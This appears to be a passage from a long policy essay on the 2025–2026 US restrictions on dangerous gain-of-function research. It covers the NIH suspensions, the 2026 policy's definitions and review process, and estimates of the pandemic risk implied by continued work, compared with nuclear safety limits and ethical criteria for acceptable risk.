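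Under the 2024 policy, agencies such as NIH would still have decided which of their own proposals needed the stricter review, as the journalist Christian Britschgi (2025) points out in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*. Critics of P3CO had disliked the same feature in that policy.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

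### Why opinion turned

Worry about this research used to be bipartisan. The Obama administration paused funding, the first Trump administration introduced P3CO, and the Biden administration wrote the 2024 policy. COVID-19 made the subject much more partisan.

Much of the argument was about one NIH grant, through which nearly $600,000 went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology over eight years for research on bat coronaviruses. Trump called for the grant to be cancelled in April 2020. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, 77 Nobel laureates protested when NIH terminated it, and that July NIH changed the termination to a suspension with new conditions.

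Critics thought the grant showed that oversight had failed. Britschgi writes that NIH kept funding gain-of-function experiments in Wuhan during the 2014 pause, and that the HHS review group never examined them after 2017. People still dispute whether the experiments met the official definitions. If they did, stricter review criteria wouldn't have helped, because the reviewers never saw the proposal. A ban has the same weakness, because someone still has to recognize the research it covers.

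By 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the director of NIH, Jay Bhattacharya, were both critics of the research. Both had asserted that gain-of-function research created the COVID-19 virus. When Trump signed the order, Bhattacharya said that such research "does not protect us from pandemics" and that the public could now refuse the risk.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) said that laboratory accidents and similar incidents likely caused both COVID-19 and the 1977 flu. The evidence is less settled than that. Even if both did start that way, neither case would be a clear argument against enhancement in particular, since probably neither virus had been enhanced.

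The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), accuses the Biden administration of lax oversight and of funding research in China. It warns of "widespread mortality" but gives no probability.

### The suspensions of 2025

On 7 May 2025, NIH stopped accepting applications for DGOF research. On 18 June, it announced that it would end support for such projects in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight, and would suspend the rest. In July it suspended more than 40 awards.

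At least 22 of these were for research on tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on the disease. NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 under the part of the order's definition that covers resistance to treatment. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies looked for genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

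NIH staff had wanted a shorter list. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a post in which NIH said that NIAID staff had identified the projects that might meet the definition, then "inappropriately" decided for themselves which ones did. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, says he included nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe.

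Scientific societies objected that the suspensions went too far. In a letter on behalf of 40 organizations, the American Society for Microbiology told Bhattacharya that NIH had halted experiments tuberculosis researchers had performed safely for more than 40 years (ASM, 2025).

Richard Ebright, a longtime critic of pathogen enhancement research, had the opposite complaint. He told Britschgi that the list included almost no research on viruses, and he accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report the projects they managed. He thought dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu should have been on the list.

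Both complaints may be right, in which case NIH stopped a lot of research that could hardly start a pandemic and let much of the research that could start one continue. The number of suspended awards is therefore a poor measure of how much risk the order removed.

### The missed deadlines

OSTP's 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025, almost 11 months before the administration released the new policy. The policy is dated 20 July 2026 and came out on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

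Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University, reviewed drafts for NIH until it let him go in August 2025. He saw no practical reason for the delay, and told Britschgi that officials had argued about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The final policy covers research in the United States too, although Ebright had feared it would cover only research abroad.

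OSTP also missed an August 2025 deadline for new rules on screening orders of synthetic DNA. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* listed a *Science* report on new US rules for such orders. These rules may be the overdue revision.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The United States Government defines DGOF research by two tests, and a project must meet both. The first is that the research seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

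1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting a helpful immune response, or making a vaccine less effective
3. making the agent resistant to drugs or other countermeasures, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

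The first outcome includes the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

The second test is that the research could lead to "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or a similar critical system. The policy's examples include an outbreak that hospitalizes so many people that the health system can't function properly, and the loss of trade in an important farm product. Harm from the release of dangerous information also counts.

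The ban therefore covers more than pandemic risks. Research on a crop fungus could meet both tests, even if the fungus can't infect people. The pathogen doesn't have to be on an official list either. UCLA (2026) told its researchers that the policy applies to all biological agents.

The H5N1 ferret studies would almost certainly meet both tests, since their aim was to find out whether the virus could become transmissible between mammals. The two bird flu projects that HHS approved in 2018 probably couldn't get federal money for the same work today.

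The ban leaves officials some discretion. According to the purpose clause, nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". But under a footnote to the definition, officials should weigh the possible benefit to vaccines and other medical countermeasures against the possible harm. They could presumably decide that a risky vaccine project isn't DGOF research. To decide this, they would compare risks with benefits without agreed numbers, as they did under P3CO.

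### A line drawn in words

The definition contains no probability. The policy never explains how large a "substantial risk" is. It does define a similar phrase, "has the potential", which applies when experts would expect an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The policy also has a category called "potential DGOF research", with yet another wording:

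| Wording | What it triggers |
|---|---|
| "Substantial risk" of a listed outcome | Ban on federal funding, if the second test is also met |
| "Could potentially result" in a listed outcome | Independent review before funding, if the second test is also met |
| "Has the potential" for DGOF, meaning a "non-trivial likelihood" | The institution must set up a review committee |

The policy gives officials no way to settle disagreements about how to classify a risk. Suppose an experiment has a 5% chance of making a flu virus more transmissible. One official might call that a substantial risk and refuse to fund the experiment. A second might call it non-trivial but not substantial, and send the project for review. A third might think 5% is highly unlikely and see no need for a review.

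These phrases all describe the chance that an experiment produces a dangerous pathogen, not the chance that the pathogen escapes. The second test requires only that serious harm "could" result, with no minimum probability. Fouchier and Lipsitch could therefore agree that the ferret studies are DGOF research, even though their estimates of the pandemic risk differ by a factor of millions.

The ban is easier to apply than a limit on pandemic risk, because officials don't have to work out how often laboratories have accidents. But it seems to treat a laboratory with excellent containment the same as any other. And because the policy sets no limit on the risk, nobody can check whether the research it still allows is safe enough.

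Small chances also add up. If 100 experiments each have a 2% chance of producing an enhanced pathogen, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

Officials might reasonably consider each of these experiments highly unlikely to produce one. As its safeguard, the policy requires scientists to immediately stop any work that may have become DGOF research and report it within 24 hours.

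### Review and penalties

Applicants for federal life sciences funding must state in writing whether their project is DGOF or potential DGOF research. If it may be either, they and a committee at their institution first analyze the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, they must also write a full assessment and a plan to prevent any DGOF research.

A new "independent third-party review body" then advises the funding agency, within 90 days if practicable. Its main job is to make sure the project stays outside the banned category. The agency still makes the final decision.

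This answers some of the complaints about P3CO. One body serves the whole government, and it must name its members and publish a report each year. It can also audit up to 25% of the cases in which scientists declared that their research raised no DGOF concern, whereas the HHS group under P3CO saw only the projects that agencies referred to it. But the body is less independent than the label "independent third-party" suggests, since the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it.

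A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose current federal funding and eligibility for more for up to five years. Agencies may treat a violation by one scientist as a violation by the employer. Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to payment, which could expose an institution to lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. Even failing to recognize unexpected DGOF research can bring penalties. Because the line between banned and allowed research is vague and the penalties are heavy, universities have good reason to avoid even allowed research that falls near it.

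### What remains possible

The ban still allows companies and foundations to pay for DGOF research, subject to other rules such as those on select agents. The government acknowledges in the policy that stopping all DGOF research in the United States would take a new law. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report privately funded DGOF research every year, but the government only encourages them to stop it. Laboratories without federal money don't have to report it, though ignoring the policy may hurt their chances of getting federal money later.

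The executive order set a deadline of 1 November 2025 for a strategy on research without federal funding. More than eight months later, the new policy provided only for a working group to explore the options. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before Congress, would create a board to review high-risk research, but the board would examine only proposals for federal funding.

Scientists can use federal money to design a dangerous pathogen on a computer, unless the project involves a country, institution or person "of concern". The policy's restrictions apply once they propose to make the pathogen. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will convene a group to monitor developments in biology and artificial intelligence, but the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.

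**Urgent research.** Agency heads can request a faster review of potential DGOF research, within 30 days, if they think the benefits exceed the risks and if the research is either critical to national security or needed to respond to a declared emergency. The policy contains no explicit waiver of the ban, and it is unclear how officials would treat a banned experiment that they considered essential in an emergency.

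**Research in other countries.** US agencies can't fund life sciences research in countries of concern, but they can fund it elsewhere if they are satisfied with the local oversight. The policy also encourages other countries to end dangerous gain-of-function research, but it doesn't bind them. Their rules differ. Canada and the Netherlands, for example, disagreed about containment for H5N1. Some laboratories, including Fouchier's, have also had funding from sources other than NIH. The ban could move some research abroad instead of ending it, and the risk could rise if it moved to less careful laboratories. But NIH has been a major funder of this research, so some projects would probably stop.

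### Supporters and critics

The government argues that the policy replaces several complex and subjective rules with "a single, clear standard" and will restore public trust. It also says it doesn't intend to impede basic research or the development of essential medical products.

NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, gave the 2025 order a more mixed review in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*. It welcomed the attempt to prevent accidents and misuse but thought the order threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics. Infectious disease experts raised the same worry about the 2026 policy in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

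ASM objected that the banned categories were too broad. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the United States should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. This is a good argument for protecting tuberculosis research, which carries little pandemic risk. It is weaker for the ferret studies, because better facilities make an escape less likely but do little to limit the deaths if one happens.

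The 2025 suspensions are the best evidence that the order's definition is vague. NIH's leaders, its staff and outside critics all used it but disagreed about dozens of projects. The 2026 definition lists nearly the same seven outcomes and also covers research that only risks producing them. But it explains "significant negative societal consequences" in more detail, which may help tuberculosis researchers show that their work isn't DGOF research. The definition's effect will depend on how agencies interpret it.

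### Putting the policy into practice

The policy set three main deadlines, counted from 20 July 2026:

| Due by | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | Agencies set up the review body |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies issue guidance to institutions |
| 16 January 2027 | Institutions set up their committees and procedures |

Another passage gives agencies 180 days for their own guidance, so the policy isn't entirely consistent about the second deadline.

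In December 2026 it was still unclear whether the government had met the first two. A 17 November summary by the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the policy but mentions neither a review body nor agency guidance. This is only weak evidence of a delay, since a short newsletter could easily leave them out.

A delay would matter most to scientists whose projects NIH has already paused. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says these projects must wait until both the guidance and the review body exist. Until then, even research that the new reviewers might approve remains suspended.

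NIH is also rewriting its general safety rules for laboratories. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the agency's guidelines on genetically engineered material to all biohazards, with fewer requirements for low-risk research. The public had until 19 October 2026 to comment on the draft.

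## How much risk does continued research imply was accepted?

To estimate the risk that funders and governments allowed by letting this research continue, multiply three numbers:

laboratories × yearly chance of a pandemic per laboratory × deaths in a pandemic = expected deaths per year

If the inputs are right, the result is the least risk that someone would have to find acceptable in order to support the work.

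Klotz found 14 institutions doing this work, which is the best available count of laboratories. He considered it a minimum, because his search would have missed unpublished work and perhaps some papers from China and elsewhere in Asia. But the 14 published only 17 papers in almost seven years, so most apparently published just one, and some may not have done this work every year. If only half were active in a typical year, the figures below for 14 laboratories would fall by half.

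### The yearly risk

| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per year | Deaths in a pandemic | Source of the death toll | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, corrected, 14 laboratories | 0.14% to 1.4% | 20 million to 1.6 billion | Their own | 28,000 to 22 million |
| Klotz, 14 laboratories | 0.5% | 290,000 to 23 million | His own | 1,500 to 120,000 |
| Gryphon, as read by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, all relevant US laboratories | 0.002% to 0.1% | 4 million to 80 million | Gryphon, for unaltered flu viruses | 80 to 80,000 |
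| Gryphon's draft, as read by Klotz, 14 laboratories | 0.00025% | 4 million to 80 million | Borrowed from the row above | 10 to 200 |
| Fouchier, 14 laboratories | Less than 1 in 2.4 billion | 1.6 billion | Borrowed from Lipsitch and Inglesby | Less than 0.7 |

The low end of each range is the lowest probability multiplied by the lowest death toll, and the high end is the highest probability multiplied by the highest death toll. For example, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the chance of a pandemic is 0.01% per laboratory-year. For fourteen laboratories, that is 0.14% a year, and 0.14% of 20 million deaths is 28,000 expected deaths a year.

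Fouchier never estimated how many people a pandemic would kill, so the table combines his figure with the highest toll anyone proposed. The result is still less than one expected death a year. With a toll of 20 million, it would be less than 0.01.

The two Gryphon rows are hard to compare with the others. The national figure apparently covers ordinary viruses too, so multiplying it by 14 or dividing it among a few laboratories would be wrong. Its death toll also comes from unaltered flu viruses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that others have suggested an altered virus could kill up to a billion people, which would raise the upper end of that row from 80,000 expected deaths a year to 1 million.

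Neither the upper end of the top row nor the bottom row is a good guide. The upper end assumes a virus that spreads like pandemic flu and still kills 60% of the people it infects. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a modelling study from the Center for Global Development, puts the average toll of respiratory pandemics at 2.5 million deaths a year. The upper end implies that 14 laboratories carry nine times that risk, which is hard to believe. Fouchier's estimate, in the bottom row, depends on safeguards failing independently.

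A more defensible estimate takes some account of the laboratories' precautions. I calculated earlier, from the exchange between Fouchier and his critics, that a very careful laboratory might have between a 1 in 800,000 and a 1 in 50,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. If all 14 were that careful, and a pandemic killed 23 million people as Klotz assumed, the expected deaths would be about 400 to 6,500 a year. If an altered virus had only a one in ten chance of being contagious among humans, that would fall to between 40 and 650, though one or two careless laboratories would raise it again.

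Klotz wrote that supporters of the research must believe either that the chance of an escape is tiny or that the benefits justify it. Natural pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, so the research would have to prevent about 1 in 400 of those deaths to make up for 6,500 expected deaths a year, or about 1 in 90 to make up for 28,000. A supporter could reasonably believe that it would prevent 1 in 400, though nobody has shown this. But even preventing every natural pandemic would not make up for 22 million expected deaths a year.

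### From the United States to the world

Millett and Snyder-Beattie scaled their US figure up to the whole world. After doubling it for misuse, they multiplied by four, on the assumption that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States:

0.002% to 0.1% × 2 × 4 = 0.016% to 0.8% a year

With the same 4 million to 80 million deaths, this comes to between 640 and 640,000 expected deaths a year.

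Both multipliers are rough. The doubling is based partly on Gryphon's break-even figure for crimes, which was not an estimate of how often they happen. The factor of four assumes that laboratories elsewhere are about as safe as American ones. If half the research were in the United States, the worldwide figure would be half as large.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also guessed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization, though they admitted that the number was "somewhat arbitrary". This gives a yearly chance of extinction or permanent collapse of between 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.25 million.

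How much the chance of extinction adds to the accepted risk depends on whether future people count. For the 7 billion people alive when they wrote, the 1 in 10,000 chance they guessed amounts to 700,000 expected deaths per pandemic, which is small next to the 4 million to 80 million deaths from the pandemic itself. But they also estimated that extinction would prevent 1.6 × 10^16 years of future human life, so the same chance amounts to an expected loss of 1.6 trillion years. At 50 years per death, the loss from a pandemic that killed 80 million people would be only 4 billion years. Someone who gives future lives equal weight would therefore conclude that governments accepted a risk hundreds of times worse than the expected deaths suggest, even if the chance of extinction is only 1 in 10,000.

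### Ten years and thirty years

Funding decisions usually cover a few years, but the research has continued for much longer. The table shows the chance of at least one pandemic if the yearly chance stays the same.

| Estimate | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, 14 laboratories | 0.14% to 1.4% | 1.4% to 13% | 4% to 34% |
| Klotz, 14 laboratories | 0.5% | 5% | 14% |
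| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, world, with misuse | 0.016% to 0.8% | 0.16% to 8% | 0.5% to 21% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, US accidents only | 0.002% to 0.1% | 0.02% to 1% | 0.06% to 3% |
| 14 very careful laboratories | 0.002% to 0.03% | 0.02% to 0.3% | 0.05% to 0.8% |
| Fouchier, 14 laboratories | Less than 1 in 2.4 billion | Less than 1 in 240 million | Less than 1 in 79 million |

If each year of funding carries a 1.4% risk of a pandemic, thirty years of funding carry about a one in three chance of at least one. An official who renews the funding annually may still think of each renewal as a small gamble.

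A waiting time such as Fouchier's "one event in 33 billion years" does not show this build-up. Klotz (2015) asked whether a similar figure was the time until a 10%, 50% or 80% chance of an event, and pointed out that the time until a 100% chance is infinite. A government would learn more from the chance of a pandemic over the period it expects the work to continue.

Even thirty years without a pandemic would be only weak evidence for the lower estimates, since the chance of going that long without one is 66% at the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and 96% at the bottom.

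### Putting a price on the risk

Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2017 that laboratories should pay for the risk they create. Reviewers deciding whether to fund a project look mainly at expenses such as salaries and equipment. They don't count the chance of a pandemic, because the harm would fall on other people. Economists call this an externality, and expect people to take too much risk when others would suffer the harm.

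Under the proposal, risk experts would estimate the expected harm from a project and convert it into a sum of money. The project's budget would include that sum, and scientists would then judge as usual whether the research was worth its full cost. Nobody would have to put a number on the benefits, as Gryphon had tried and failed to do. A cheap but high-risk experiment would become expensive and would have to compete with other uses of the money.

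Farquhar and colleagues described two ways to set the price, one of which is to make laboratories buy liability insurance. Insurers have a reason to estimate risks accurately because they lose money if they underestimate them, and they could charge less to a laboratory with better safeguards. Governments would probably have to change the law so that a laboratory was liable for an accident even if nobody could prove negligence. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England because of badly maintained drains. No one could establish which party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and consumers bore the costs.

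No insurer could pay for a pandemic, and the many universities that insure themselves would run out of money even sooner. The US nuclear industry faced a smaller version of this problem, and Congress dealt with it in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act made plant operators strictly liable for accidents and required them to buy as much insurance as the market offered. Later amendments also require the operators to jointly cover more than $10 billion of further costs. But they don't have to set this money aside in advance, so the whole industry carries a large uninsured risk.

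The alternative is for a government body to assess the risk and charge laboratories for it. This would also cover misuse. If a terrorist used a published method, a court would struggle to decide which laboratory was liable, but a charge paid in advance doesn't require anyone to settle that. But laboratories would have a reason to lobby for a low assessment, and no insurer would stand to lose money if they succeeded.

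Either approach could discourage laboratories from reporting accidents if reporting raised their costs. Farquhar and colleagues suggested forbidding insurers to raise premiums after an accident, or leaving recent accidents out of the government's calculation. They also suggested larger research budgets to offset the new expense, since they wanted to move money toward safer research without shrinking the field. If only some countries introduced a charge, some research might move to the others, though Farquhar and colleagues expected many scientists to prefer to stay at leading laboratories.

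### What would one laboratory-year cost?

Farquhar and colleagues gave no price for a laboratory-year, but one can calculate it by putting a value on each life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that each death means 50 lost years of life, and write that rich countries typically consider it reasonable to pay up to $100,000 in health care for an extra year of healthy life. On these figures, a life is worth $5 million.

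At the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, a laboratory-year carries 2,000 expected deaths. The charge would be

2,000 × $5 million = $10 billion per laboratory-year.

For comparison, the US government expected to spend almost $13 billion on all its health security programs in 2017. The World Bank estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimal standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years, and would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. At $10 billion, one laboratory-year costs as much as three to five years of that work, so no funder would choose the laboratory.

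For a very careful laboratory and a pandemic that kills 23 million people, the same calculation gives about $140 million to $2.3 billion a year. With Fouchier's estimate, it gives at most $240,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. A different value for each life wouldn't change the conclusion much. At $100,000 per life, one-fiftieth of the value used here, the $10 billion charge would still be $200 million.

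A cap on liability would greatly reduce the fair premium. At $5 million each, 20 million deaths would cost $100 trillion. If the law capped liability at $10 billion, an insurer would cover only one ten-thousandth of this, and the fair premium would fall from $10 billion to $1 million. The public would carry the rest of the risk without payment, much as it does now. Insurance with such a cap would still favor safer laboratories over more dangerous ones, but its price would give a funder little indication of whether the research was worth its cost to society.

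### How does this compare with the limits for nuclear power?

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does state in numbers how much risk it considers acceptable. Its inspectors use the limits in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* to judge whether a site is safe enough. These are the figures in a revised draft, which ONR opened for comment in July 2026 and planned to finalize that December, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026):

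| Risk from radiation accidents | Unacceptable above | Too low to need further scrutiny below |
|---|---|---|
| One person's chance of death, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that accidents at a site kill 100 or more people, per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

ONR calls the upper limit the "basic safety level" and shortens it to BSL, which has nothing to do with biosafety levels.

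The UK limit of 1 in 10,000 is the wrong row to compare with a laboratory's chance of causing a pandemic, because ONR's figure is the risk of death to one individual. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit as "per plant-year", which a reader could take to mean the chance that a plant kills anybody. On that reading, a laboratory would seem to be just within the limit, since Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the chance of a pandemic is also 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year.

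The same laboratory poses very little risk to any one person. Its 2,000 expected deaths a year are spread over 7 billion people, so each person's risk is about 1 in 3.5 million a year, low enough that ONR's inspectors wouldn't look further. But the relevant limit for a pandemic is the one for accidents that kill 100 or more people, and the laboratory's risk is ten times that limit. At the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the risk is 100 times the limit, and Klotz's estimate is about 37 times the limit. A very careful laboratory could be anywhere from one-eighth of the limit to twice the limit, and Fouchier's estimate is far below even the lower threshold.

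This comparison is generous to the laboratories, because ONR has one limit for all accidents that kill 100 or more people. An accident that kills exactly 100 people once in 100,000 years causes 0.001 expected deaths a year. A laboratory whose virus could kill 23 million people would stay within that rate only if it started a pandemic no more than once in 23 billion years. Of all the published estimates, only Fouchier's is that low. ONR doesn't scale its limit this way, and accidents at nuclear sites could also kill far more than 100 people, so the stricter standard is only one possible reading of what the regulator would want.

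ONR's limits are also not absolute. ONR (2026) explains that the new draft calls them "risk indicators" instead of "numerical targets". They have no legal status, and the law's basic requirement is to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A site over the upper limit can keep operating for a while if its operator shows that no improvement is practicable in the short term. Inspectors would also want a plan to reduce the risk, and would otherwise consider shutting the site.

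Even below the lower threshold, inspectors can stop asking for improvements only if the risk estimate is credible and the operator has supplied enough evidence for them to judge it. A laboratory that relied on Fouchier's figure would have to justify his two 100-fold reductions.

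## Does continuing the research show that anyone accepted the risk?

If Lipsitch and Inglesby are right, 14 laboratories doing this work cause at least 28,000 expected deaths a year. That doesn't show that the governments that funded them accepted this risk, because accepting a risk requires knowing about it and being able to stop it.

### What did the people in charge believe?

Supporters of the research mostly thought it was safe. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that sponsored the ferret studies, wrote in 2012 that the scientists had worked "under the safest and most secure conditions" (quoted in Selgelid 2016, an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned). Others argued that vaccinating the workers and taking other precautions made Fouchier's laboratory about as safe as a BSL-4 laboratory.

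Someone who believed Fouchier's estimate accepted less than one expected death a year from all 14 laboratories. If the critics are right, that person greatly underestimated the danger, but this doesn't show that they were willing to accept the higher risk.

But this defense requires officials to have been nearly certain that Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates were wrong. An official who saw even a 1% chance that their lowest figure was right would still have accepted 280 expected deaths a year. To expect less than one death a year, the official would have to put that chance below 1 in 28,000, and nobody had good grounds to be that sure.

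Before 2014, officials may not have judged whether the risk was acceptable. In 2013, HHS adopted rules requiring it to weigh the risks and benefits before funding experiments to make H5N1 or H7N9 bird flu spread between mammals. In May 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani pointed out that nobody had published such an analysis, and weren't sure anyone had done one. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, made the same complaint about American and European funders in *The Irrationality of GOF Avian Influenza Virus Research* (2014).

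Lipsitch wrote in *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent* (Scientific American, 2015) that society had "never before knowingly accepted such risks for the sake of scientific experiments". By his account, researchers began to discuss the new risks about ten years earlier, but the discussion soon stalled and the experiments went ahead anyway. Officials who never worked out the risk can't have knowingly accepted it, although they may be to blame for not working it out.

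The 2018 approvals are a better example of acceptance. HHS reviewers approved two projects when they could already read the rival estimates and the Gryphon study and knew that experts disagreed about the danger. They must have found some risk acceptable, but HHS hasn't disclosed how large they thought it was.

The lack of routine testing of laboratory workers also suggests that people underestimated or ignored the risk. Anyone who knowingly accepted a large risk would have had a strong reason to take such a simple precaution.

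### Did anyone decide on the total?

NIH and HHS judged proposals one at a time, so a reviewer could approve a single project and still find the combined risk of 14 laboratories unacceptable.

Even if each project's benefits justify its own risk, the benefits of all the projects together may not justify the combined risk, because the benefits probably don't add up the way the risks do. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, said in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) that Fouchier and Kawaoka had found different mutations with comparable effects, all in the same viral protein. The second study usefully confirmed the first, but it presumably added less knowledge, and it carried its own risk of an accident. A tenth study of the same question would probably add even less. Reviewers who judge each project separately and ignore this overlap will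 approve too many.

In the United States, one committee could have considered the combined risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby counted more than 250 active NIH projects with influenza, SARS, MERS or coronavirus in their titles, but the 2014 pause initially affected only 18, few enough to review together. The government was therefore responsible for the combined risk of the work it funded, but it didn't necessarily choose that level of risk, because it may never have added it up.

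No one could have done the same for the whole world. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that one country usually learned of another's experiments when a journal published them. The worldwide total exists, but no decision-maker ever saw it.

### Who was asked?

About 95% of the world's population lives outside the United States. If an escaped virus killed people everywhere at the same rate, about 1,900 of the 2,000 expected deaths at the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would be in other countries. Poor countries would probably have more than their share of the deaths, since they have fewer hospitals and less access to vaccines.

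The public had little say at home either. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University whom Selgelid quotes, called it unethical to put so many people at risk and then consult only scientists, often a small group of them with conflicts of interest. Lipsitch wrote in Scientific American that society accepts that a few people may catch an infection and even die while doing necessary science, but that those people, unlike the public, chose the work.

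Getting everyone's consent would be impossible, and we don't usually demand it. Anyone who drives down a street puts the residents at some risk without asking them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose view Selgelid discusses, thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of each person exposed. Driving arguably qualifies, since most people benefit from roads.

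Pathogen enhancement research meets this condition less well. A family in a country that can't afford pandemic vaccines shares the danger but gets little of the benefit. The bioethicist Alta Charo said at a National Academies workshop that the benefits would go disproportionately to richer people and countries.

Selgelid thinks Hansson's condition is too strict if it allows no exceptions, because science as a whole benefits some people much more than others. He treats fairness as a matter of degree, so a government can make the research more acceptable by sharing the resulting vaccines, protecting the countries most at risk and compensating anyone harmed.

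An elected government can accept some risks on behalf of its own citizens without polling them, but not on behalf of people in other countries. Continued funding may therefore be evidence of what a government tolerated, but it is very weak evidence of what the people at risk would tolerate.

### What does the later ban add?

The 2026 ban on federal funding could show that the public had never accepted the risk and finally got its way, or it could reflect a change of politics, since the government cited no new estimate of the risk.

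Sutton's experience supports the political reading. In 2018 he proposed to add newly discovered mutations to H7N9 and test whether they made it spread more easily between ferrets. After a three-year review, his proposal was refused, and NIH let him work only with a weakened strain. Undark attributes the refusal to alarm over COVID-19 and a possible laboratory leak. Yet in 2018 HHS had approved a project on the airborne transmission of the same virus.

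Still, a political change can reflect a real change in what people believe. Lipsitch told Undark that COVID-19, whatever its origin, had shown people that a global pandemic is not "a storybook or science fiction concern". Someone who had just lived through one might reasonably take a 1 in 1,000 chance of another more seriously. We can't tell from a ban alone whether people think an accident is more likely, think it would be worse, or are less willing to accept the risk.

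The ban isn't clear evidence that the government now finds the risk intolerable, since private funders can still pay for the work. Selgelid notes that a government may refuse to fund research only because taxpayers' money has better uses. He recommended social research on how much risk people are willing to take and for what. A good survey of that kind would be better evidence of public tolerance than the funding or the ban.

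### When is a tolerated risk acceptable?

People put up with risks because they don't know about them, are used to them or can't change them. Even if a government knowingly accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic, it may have been wrong to do so.

Lipsitch and Galvani take their standard from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments on people that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. Two of its requirements are necessity, meaning that an experiment should produce benefits no other method could provide, and proportionality, meaning that the risk should never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. The code protects people who take part in experiments, and Lipsitch and Galvani argue that its principles apply with even more force when an experiment endangers people who never took part.

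Selgelid includes both requirements among his eight criteria, along with the fair sharing of risks and benefits. In his framework, a study can do better or worse on each criterion but doesn't have to pass any of them, and a very important research question can justify more risk.

Even people who agree on all the numbers may disagree about what is proportionate. Selgelid illustrates this with invented figures for H5N1:

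| | Don't do the research | Do the research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a natural pandemic | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a pandemic from an accident or misuse | None | 1.1% |
| Expected deaths | 10 million | 9.66 million |
| Worst case | 100 million deaths | 2.5 billion deaths |

The research saves lives on average because it has a one in two chance of producing measures that cut a natural pandemic's death toll from 100 million to 40 million. A government that minimizes expected deaths would therefore fund it, while one that tries to make the worst case as mild as possible would refuse.

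Neither rule is obviously right. To illustrate the problem with the first, Selgelid describes a bet on one roll of a die, in which you lose $100,000 on a six and win $20,001 on anything else. On average you gain 83 cents, but almost nobody would risk $100,000 for that. The second rule is too cautious, because it would forbid research with enormous benefits if its worst case were even slightly worse than doing nothing.

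This also makes it harder to infer how likely a government thinks a disaster is from whether it funds the research. If one government funds it and another refuses, they may agree about the probabilities and differ only in how willing they are to accept a small chance of disaster.

### What was the risk taken for?

Virologists usually give three reasons for the experiments: to prove what a virus can do, to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and to help those officials choose which vaccines to prepare.

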